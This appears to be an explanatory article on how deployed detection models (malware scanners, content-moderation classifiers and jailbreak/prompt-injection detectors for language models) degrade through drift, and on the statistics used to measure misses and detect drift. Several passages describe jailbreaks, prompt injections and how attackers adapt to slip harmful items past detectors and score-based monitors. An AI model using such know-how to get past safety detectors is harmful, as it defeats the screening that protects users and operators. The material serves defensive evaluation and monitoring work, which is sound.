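# Drift, missed detections and red-team testing of deployed detection models

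## What does a detection model do, and what counts as a miss?

A detection model, or detector, is a program that sorts incoming items into harmful and harmless. Antivirus software sorts files this way, mail services sort messages, banks sort card payments and social networks sort posts. Many detectors are classifiers trained on examples. Engineers collect past items, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a model on the measurable properties (features) that tell the two groups apart. Over the months or years that the model is in service, ordinary traffic changes, and attackers change their harmful items to get them past the detector. Owners tend to complain when a file or post is wrongly blocked, but often nobody reports a harmful item that gets through, so operators usually know much less about what their detector misses than about what it flags.

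### Score, threshold and four outcomes

A detector typically computes a score for each item, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like the harmful examples from training. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. A flag may lead to deletion, a warning label or a human reviewer. An item is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

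*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a test of a malicious software (malware) scanner on 30,233 files. Of the 17,211 malicious files, the scanner flagged 16,966 (true positives) and passed 245 (false negatives, or misses). Of the 13,022 harmless files, it passed 12,769 (true negatives) and flagged 253 (false positives, or false alarms).

Content-moderation filters work on the same principle. On the social network Bluesky, a commercial classifier scores the images in posts on about a hundred visual categories, and fixed rules turn some of those scores into labels. In the published version of the rules, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the whole service, including its human moderators, in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe. The service had labelled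 6 of these and missed the other 21.

A newer kind of detector screens the prompts that people and programs send to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, counts four kinds of prompt as malicious: requests for restricted content, jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play or framing to get round the model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in an e-mail or document that the model processes) and attempts to extract hidden system information. Under this definition, a miss is a malicious prompt that reaches the model unflagged. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described how they screen live traffic, according to an overview in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models.

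In all of these cases, a miss is defined relative to some better judgement of what was harmful. For Bluesky, two of the auditors rated each post and a third settled their disagreements, which arose on about 9% of posts. For malware, the judgement often comes from combining the results of many antivirus products. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing scanners, labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The wait matters because the dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 products flagged at first, and a count of misses on the day those files appeared would have left them all out.

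### One day of traffic

Test collections often contain a much larger share of harmful items than live traffic does. For example, more than half the files in the *Bytes to Threats* test were malicious. In a more realistic hypothetical, 1,000,000 items arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The detector flags 90% of the harmful items and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
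|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 passed | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Each of the usual rates is one number in this table divided by another, and most confusion about them comes from losing track of the denominator.

| Rate | Meaning | On this day |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful items ÷ all items | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
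| Recall | caught ÷ all harmful items | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | missed ÷ all harmful items | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ all harmless items | 9,990 ÷ 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | caught ÷ all flagged items | 900 ÷ 10,890 = 8.3% |
| False omission rate | missed ÷ all unflagged items | 100 ÷ 989,110 = 0.01% |

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate can still have low precision. When harmless items outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts how Stefan Axelsson made the argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives an example with one harmful item for every hundred harmless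 ones, where a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 catches. The scanner in *Bytes to Threats* had a precision of 98.5% on its test files, but with the same recall and false-positive rate on the imaginary day, its precision would be just under 5%.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector sorts correctly, is not a useful measure when harm is rare. The detector's accuracy on this day is 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

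The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to mix up because both count the same 100 missed items. The miss rate divides them by the 1,000 harmful items, which gives 10%. The false omission rate divides them by the 989,110 unflagged items, which gives about 1 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the miss rate. An operator who samples unflagged items and finds one harmful item in 10,000 might feel reassured, even though the model is missing a tenth of all harmful items. On Bluesky the ratio between the two rates was smaller because unsafe posts were more common. The 21 misses were 78% of the unsafe posts in the sample and 2% of the unlabelled ones.

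Papers also use these names inconsistently. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on intrusion detection in industrial plants, uses both "miss rate" and "false-negative rate" to mean misses divided by all attacks, which is the common usage. But some papers use "false-negative rate" for what the table calls the false omission rate, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing two published figures.

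### Moving the threshold

The 10% miss rate applies to one threshold setting. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector flags more of everything, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising the threshold does the opposite. The middle row of the table below shows the detector from the imaginary day. The other rows show the same detector at other settings, with made-up but plausible recall and false-positive rates.

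| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 30 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41% |

A model that flags every item has a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate. Joyce and colleagues give both for their baseline malware classifier, which caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. They add that many malware-detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that stricter setting, the same classifier can't catch more malicious files and may catch fewer. A strict threshold can cause many misses. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), an Android malware classifier that flagged an app only when its score was well above the decision boundary missed about one malicious app in three.

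A fair comparison of two detectors holds the false alarm rate fixed. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor that used a second language model to read the text. The 5% and 93.1% figures need to be compared with care because the first refers to whole conversations and the second to passages within them.

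A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Neither accounts for prevalence, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when harmful items are rare.

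Lowering the threshold would fix only some misses. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky's automated system had passed. In 22 of them, a score that the rules use was fairly high but below its threshold. In the other 14, the only high scores were in categories that no rule used, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have caught them.

### Three kinds of drift

The figures so far describe a detector at one moment. Drift is a change over time in the items that reach the detector, or in how their features relate to whether they are harmful. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the standard definitions, which use X for an item's features and Y for its true class, harmful or harmless.

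A change in inputs, also called covariate shift or data drift, means that P(X), the mix of features in the traffic, changes while P(Y|X), the chance that an item with given features is harmful, stays the same. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware filter with its threshold fixed at 0.5 flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains (compilers and related tools that turn source code into programs), but 29.9% of harmless files from an unfamiliar toolchain. On the imaginary day, that change would raise false alarms from about 900 to almost 300,000, with no attacker involved.

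Prevalence can also change. In the pure form of this drift, called prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the mix of features within each class, stays the same. Suppose a phishing campaign ends and harmful items drop from 1,000 a day to 100. The detector now catches 90 and misses 10, so its miss rate is still 10%. Its false-positive rate is also still 1%, but its precision falls from 8.3% to 0.9%, and its false omission rate improves tenfold. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proves in general that recall and the false-positive rate at a given moment do not depend on prevalence, while precision does. An alarm tied to precision can therefore go off even when the detector works as well as before.

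That result holds only if the remaining harmful items resemble the earlier ones. If the phishing messages were unusually easy to catch, recall will fall when they stop arriving. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, that this kind of drift rarely occurs on its own.

The remaining kind is concept drift, in which P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the features, changes. For example, a mail filter may have learned to treat links to a certain file-sharing site as a sign of ordinary office mail. If criminals start distributing malware through that site, messages with the same features become much more likely to be harmful, but the filter will keep giving them low scores until someone retrains it on newly labelled examples.

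These kinds of drift can overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a change in prevalence usually alters P(Y|X) too. This is why sources classify prevalence changes differently. Prati and de Faria call them "virtual" drift because they hold that the decision boundary remains valid, whereas *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) calls them "real". Drift can happen overnight, develop over months, or bring back an earlier pattern.

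Some drift is deliberate. In their 2012 study, Singh and his co-authors separate malware changes that come from ordinary programming (new functions, bug fixes, a different compiler) from automatic disguises meant to make each copy look different to a scanner. In more than 3,500 samples from three malware families, spanning over five years, they found negligible drift in short instruction sequences once they had removed the outer disguise. They caution that three families and one type of feature are too few to generalize to all malware, but the result suggests that how much drift a detector faces depends partly on which features it uses. An attacker who can observe how a detector responds may target those features next. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* therefore recommends that evaluations assume, in most cases, an adaptive attacker who searches for weaknesses in the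 particular system being tested.

### Monitoring and red-teaming

Monitoring is the continuous observation of a system in production. It can show when live traffic or the detector's output changes from its earlier pattern, though Naveed and colleagues note that the true labels are often unavailable at that point. A red-team exercise is an authorised test in which people or programs act as attackers. It can show what a determined opponent would get past the detector, including with methods that have not yet appeared in live traffic.

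MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an open community for software security. Its GenAI Security Project has more than 30,000 members, according to OWASP (2026), and publishes guidance on the risks of generative AI and how to reduce them.

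## How fast do detection models get worse after deployment?

Published measurements vary widely. Over nine months, one jailbreak detector went from missing almost no jailbreaks to missing about one in twenty. A malware classifier still worked well twelve weeks after its training data ended, while Android malware classifiers that nobody updated for years missed more than half of all malware. The results differ partly because some attacks change faster than others, and partly because researchers set up their tests differently.

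### A jailbreak detector over ten months

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector that screens chatbot prompts got worse over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, then ran it unchanged on the other nine months.

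At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. On a day with 1,000 harmful prompts, that would mean 55 misses instead of 2. The decay looks smaller at a threshold that allows more false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% of jailbreaks in the final month.

These figures come from partly simulated traffic. The researchers had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they drew ten a day at random from 76 on JailbreakChat, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts. The same texts recur many times with different harmful requests attached, so a detector that has learned one text gets credit for it repeatedly. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. Detectors could well get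 worse faster in live traffic. The data are also old, and the 5.5% figure applies to jailbreaks that people wrote for the chatbots of 2023.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Frequent retraining is the obvious remedy, but it normally requires people to label new prompts. Piet and colleagues tried retraining with human labels for only the first month. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trained a new detector for the following week. For comparison, they also retrained weekly on the true labels.

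| | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Miss rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The table gives averages over the whole period after training, so the detector that was never retrained shows 4.2% in the table but 5.5% in the final month. The detector's own labels worked as well as the true ones.

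Retraining a detector on its own labels can only work while drift is slow. If a new jailbreak is a variation on an old one, the detector may score it somewhat lower than the original but still above the threshold, so it enters the training data with the correct label. The retrained detector learns the new wording and is more likely to recognise the next variation. But an entirely new kind of jailbreak may score below the threshold from the start. It then enters the training data labelled as harmless, and retraining teaches the detector to let it through.

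In some of the other experiments, the method easily lost its advantage. When humans labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-labelling detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, while a detector that was never retrained missed 4.5%. Retraining on true labels kept misses at 0.2% on either schedule. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-labelling from the one-week start was slightly worse than never retraining, with 2.5% of jailbreaks missed against 2.0%. The researchers ran most of these variants only once, so a gap of half a point could be chance.

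A low prevalence of jailbreaks may be a bigger obstacle in practice. About one prompt in six in this dataset is a jailbreak, so at a 0.1% false-positive rate the detector raises about 20 false alarms and catches nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, and almost all of its "harmful" labels are right. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same error rates would produce roughly one false alarm for every catch, and about half of the "harmful" examples in each retraining round would be harmless prompts.

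Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, for new kinds of jailbreaks. It tests what a prompt does, regardless of its wording. When the chatbot gives a harmful response, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches ten other harmful requests to it and sends these to a small language model. If the replies cover at least five different categories of harm, the system classifies the text as a general-purpose jailbreak.

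On the main dataset, this approach was less accurate than the retrained detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. But it did much better than the self-labelling detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the training data. Among prompts that had drawn a harmful response, it caught 51% for one method and 79% for the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector. Since it acts only after the chatbot has answered, it is more useful for discovering new attacks than for blocking them. Analysts could then add confirmed examples to the ordinary detector's training data.

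### Why the test has to follow the calendar

Malware researchers have much longer records, but many of their published results hide decay. A common method is cross-validation: the researcher shuffles all the samples, splits them into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. This method ignores dates, so the classifier often trains on files that are newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware also comes in families, groups of programs that share code. Shuffling puts a few members of nearly every family into the training data, but a deployed classifier encounters families that did not exist when it was trained.

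Most of these studies report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect detector scores 1. Precision depends on prevalence, so F1 does too. The detector from the imaginary day in the previous section has 90% recall, but its F1 is only 0.15.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test:

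- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- In each test period, the harmful and harmless samples must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can appear to detect malware when it is really telling old apps from new ones, for instance by noticing functions that Android introduced in a particular year.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real traffic, which they put at about 10% for Android apps in the years they studied.

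The share of malware in the test set can alone greatly change a classifier's score. One classifier had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

To summarise decay in a single figure, they use the area under time (AUT). The tester computes a measure such as F1 for each month, averages each pair of neighbouring months, and then averages the results. For N monthly values P₁ to Pₙ:

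AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] ÷ (N − 1)

Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, even though its F1 in the fourth month would be 0.20 higher. For this reason, Kan and colleagues also compute AUT over shorter windows.

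They applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, training on 2014 and testing on the next four years. Drebin, a classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, had an F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation, but its AUT for F1 over the 48 test months was 0.50. The AUT was 0.75 for precision and only 0.39 for recall, so most of the loss came from missed malware. A neural network using the same features had an F1 of 0.84 in cross-validation and an AUT of 0.49. It held up better than Drebin in the second year but had no lasting advantage.

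The decline was also very uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 near the end of the fourth and 0.14 in the final three months. Someone who tested it only during the recovery late in the fourth year would have badly misjudged where its performance was heading.

### Malware detectors over months and years

An Android malware classifier trained on one year of data fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. This often-quoted result comes from Chen and colleagues, as cited in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025). F1 does not separate missed malware from false alarms, but if precision had stayed at 0.99, recall would have dropped to about 62%.

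Sabbah and colleagues compared nine learning algorithms on two Android datasets and found drift in almost every case. The choice of algorithm made little difference, but they used default settings throughout, and tuning might have revealed larger differences. Large language models given only a few examples did well at detection but were also affected by drift.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compiled the longest record, *LAMDA*, a dataset of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each of those years as a baseline test, and never retrained them. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, gave typical results.

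| Test period | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three classifiers missed between 64% and 70% in the last period. False alarms fell over the same years, so an operator who judged the detector by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

The 64% is best read as a measure of how much malware changed, since no sensible operator would leave a malware classifier unchanged for a decade. Performance varied widely around the averages, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovering from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again between 2023 and 2024. The results also depend on the dataset. When Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on APIGraph, an older Android collection, LightGBM missed 22% of malware in the year after training and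 48% the year after that, then levelled off at about 45% for 2015–2018.

Methods that keep learning can also look better on short records than on long ones. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that a leading method which asks analysts to label the most uncertain apps reached an F1 of 92.4% on the seven years of APIGraph but only 43% on LAMDA. The paper's own method, which also learns from unlabelled apps, reached 77.7% on LAMDA. The paper stresses that labels are scarce, since an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, while more than 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month.

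One possible way to avoid this is to use a detector that doesn't learn from old malware samples. In *Moirae*, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run each app for two minutes and judge it from its screens, its responses to taps and the system functions it called. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the agents caught 83% of malware. Six conventional detectors, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, caught between 47% and 86%.

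The paper reports higher accuracy for the agents than for any of the six conventional detectors, but that comparison is doubtful. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that malware made up about a quarter of the apps in the agents' test and about half in the others'. They also imply a false-positive rate of about 9% for the agents, against 16% for the best conventional detector. That is a real advantage, but few operators could accept even 9%. The language models may also have learned about malware from 2017 to 2021 during their own training, an advantage they would not have with next year's malware.

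Detection models can get only slightly worse over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained their classifier on 52 weeks of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on the following 12 weeks, so the 94.48% recall mentioned earlier reflects up to three months of drift. They conclude that their features resist drift over short periods. But they give no comparable score for files from the training period, so the size of any early drop is unknown.

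The overall figure probably held up because few malicious test files came from new families. Their test weeks contained 75 new families with at least ten files each, but these made up only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files, or 0.9%. Even if the classifier had missed all of those files, its overall miss rate would have risen by less than a percentage point.

New malware families were harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.90 when the only malicious files were from new families. Some of that gap arises because malicious files made up half of the first test set and under 1% of the second. The area fell to 0.57 when the only malicious files were ones that antivirus products had initially missed,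 even though malicious files were about twice as common in that test as in the one for new families. However, these files came from all 64 weeks, so the 0.57 reflects evasion more than the age of the classifier.

Malware families can turn over faster than those numbers indicate. For *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) collected Windows malware each month from March to December 2024. Each month's collection contained 81 to 126 families, 27% to 50% of which had not appeared the month before. Some of these may have been old families returning, and even many new families can account for few files.

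Li and Bertino adapted their classifier each month without new human labels. The classifier predicted labels for the new files, and they trained it on those predictions after discarding the uncertain ones. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6% over a classifier that was not updated, and came within 4% of one trained on true labels. The method worked best when each class had at least 244 new samples. It worked less well when some classes had very few, which is likely for a family that has only just appeared.

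### Why decay is uneven

If a few malware families cause most of the misses, a detector's average decline is of little use for predicting next month's performance. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues looked for the causes of a large drop in performance on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained one classifier on the first six months of data. For each later month, they trained another on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and compared the two on the other half. Where the newer classifier did much better, they checked which apps accounted for the difference.

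Most of the drop came from two families, Dnotua and Airpush, and changes in harmless apps contributed little. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common only in the third year. Classifiers trained on any one of the other four families in the analysis caught at most 1.2% of it, but one trained on six months of Dnotua caught 98.7% of the later samples, so one batch of labeled Dnotua samples would have largely fixed the problem. Airpush was in the training data from the beginning but then changed. A classifier trained on its early samples caught only 51% of later ones, so detecting Airpush required repeated updates. A third family, Revmob, hardly changed, and a classifier trained on its first six months caught every later sample.

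The analysis covers only the five largest families, so it can't show the combined contribution of many small ones. Researchers also disagree about which families change. In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues classed Airpush as relatively stable and Dnotua as erratic, nearly the reverse of what Chow and colleagues found. The two teams used different data and measured different things. Haque and colleagues compared each year's features with those of the year before, so a family that changes a little every year can look stable even if those changes add up to a large one.

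How fast a model gets worse also depends on the features it uses. The 2012 study by Singh and colleagues found negligible drift in short instruction sequences once the outer disguise was removed, and a classifier retrained on newer samples was barely more accurate than the original. The Android classifiers above rely on features such as permissions and the web addresses named in an app, which may change more readily than the underlying program logic. But a detector can use instruction sequences only if it can first remove the disguise.

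Because decay is uneven, an operator who retrains on a fixed schedule will make many unnecessary updates, and a family like Dnotua can still arrive the day after one. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when an automatic test found that the incoming files had changed. Across 400 experiments, retraining only when the test found a change was far more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals, and it required many fewer new models.

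## How do drift tests work, and what do they overlook?

Retraining in response to alarms works only if they go off when the detector needs retraining. Some automatic drift tests need no labels. They compare recent items with a reference window, an earlier batch of data such as the training set or the first month in service. Other tests track the detector's error rate, which requires labels. Naveed and colleagues observe that operators use drift as a stand-in for performance because labels are often missing in production. Drift is a poor stand-in when harmful items are rare, because a test can go off when harmless traffic changes and fail to go off when the detector goes from catching most harmful items to missing most of them.

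### Comparing recent items with a reference window

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The operator divides the values of one feature, or the detector's scores, into bins and compares the share of items in each bin then and now. If bin i held a share rᵢ of the reference window and holds a share cᵢ of the current one, then

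PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

Suppose a detector's scores fall into three bins, and some items have moved from the lowest bin to the highest.

| Score | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.063. No product can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel out.

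*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 requires a closer look, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. Under this rule, a PSI of 0.063 requires no action, but the rule doesn't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of current items roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With three bins, that product would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. At a PSI of 0.063, about 100 items are enough to exceed this level, and with 10,000 items the mix has almost certainly changed.

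Small samples cause the opposite problem. In simulations with ten equal bins and no change, Potgieter and colleagues found that the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 items, but in only 0.9% of samples of 100. They propose a test in which the operator decides beforehand how large a shift in any bin is acceptable, and the alarm level then depends on the sample size and the number of bins.

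The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value x, it takes the share of items at or below x in each window, F_ref(x) and F_cur(x), and finds the largest gap:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

In the three-bin example, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in the reference window and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in the current one, so D is 0.1. For a continuous measure and two windows of n items each, D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.086 for windows of 500 items and 0.0019 for windows of a million. On a busy service, almost any real change is therefore statistically significant, even if it matters little. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in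 practice.

Both PSI and KS usually look at one feature at a time, so they can overlook a change in how features combine. Links and unknown senders might each stay as common as before in a mail stream while the links begin to come mostly from unknown senders. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity close to 1 for nearly identical items and close to 0 for very different ones:

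MMD² = (mean k within the reference window) + (mean k within the current window) − 2 × (mean k between the windows)

If both windows come from the same source, items resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, and MMD² is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the software pools all the items, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new windows and recomputes MMD². The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran MMD on no more than 1,000 new items in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of drift tests on image data, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window size.

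Another way to compare many features at once is to train a classifier to tell old items from new, as described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The tester labels every reference item 0 and every current item 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. The labels record only which window an item came from, so nobody has to judge whether it is harmful. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on n held-out items will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

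With 1,000 held-out items, the classifier's accuracy at telling old items from new is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 52.6%. If the windows differ just enough for the classifier to be right 52% of the time, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 35% chance of an alarm with 1,000 items and about 81% with 4,000. An analyst can also see what has changed by looking at the items that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

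In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best approach overall was to run ordinary statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier instead of on the raw features. This is convenient for operators, who already have the detector's scores. But if attackers learn to make harmful items score as harmless, the distribution of scores may barely change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change while such outputs stay the same, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attack.

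### Following the error rate

If true labels arrive soon after each decision, an operator can monitor errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p over the i items seen so far, along with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores p_min and s_min, the values from the moment when p + s was lowest. The rules are:

- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

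If the error rate p is 1% after 10,000 items, its standard deviation s is about 0.1 percentage points, so the drift alarm goes off when p + s reaches 1.3%. A variant called EDDM measures the number of items between consecutive errors.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a list of recent results and tries out different points at which to cut it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts have clearly different averages, it reports drift and discards the older part. In the basic version, the difference must exceed

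ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m))

where n is the total number of results, δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of n₀ and n₁ results. With 10,000 results in each part and δ at 0.002, ε is 4.2 percentage points. Many implementations use a finer threshold when errors are rare. ADWIN can also follow a number that needs no labels, such as the detector's average score.

In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) used these methods to decide when to update Android malware classifiers. They also tried KSWIN, which uses the KS test to compare the newest part of a sliding window with the rest. On one stream of about 285,000 apps, with the same type of classifier and update method, DDM raised 14 drift alarms, KSWIN 70, ADWIN 78 and EDDM 118. Although EDDM raised the most alarms, the classifier updated on them had an F1 of only 0.40, while the other three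 scored between 0.66 and 0.72.

Such experiments supply a true label for every app, which operators rarely have. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) write in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* that methods that track error rates are of limited use for malware because labels usually arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay in payment fraud at 30 to 180 days.

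The overall error rate, which is one minus accuracy, can hide missed items even when labels arrive promptly. Ceschin and colleagues tested one classifier on a collection in which about 4% of the apps were malware. In cross-validation, its accuracy was 99.23% and its recall 85.85%. When they trained it on the older half of the collection and tested it on the newer half, accuracy slipped to 98.20% while recall fell to 58.36%. On the imaginary day in the first section, the detector's error rate is 1.01%. If the detector missed every harmful item, that rate would rise only to 1.10%.

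One remedy is to track errors on harmful and harmless items separately. *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines* (Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin) does this for two Android datasets. On the first, the separate error rates showed that the classifier's decline came from malware. On both, retraining when either class drifted worked better than waiting for the overall error rate to trigger an alarm.

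They also found that false alarms became more common as the classes became less balanced, especially with ADWIN's default settings. They counted an alarm from the overall error rate as false if neither class had a matching alarm, so the definition depends on their own scheme. A separate error rate for harmful items requires labels for the harmful items that the detector missed, which are the hardest labels to get.

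### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Run once a day for 30 days, it will produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 79%. Most operators also monitor many features. With 14 independent features tested every day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about half the days.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 features, each test then uses a level of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5%. This makes each test less sensitive. In a KS test, the gap between the windows must be about 30% larger than without the correction to set off an alarm, or about 60% larger if the operator also corrects for 30 days of testing.

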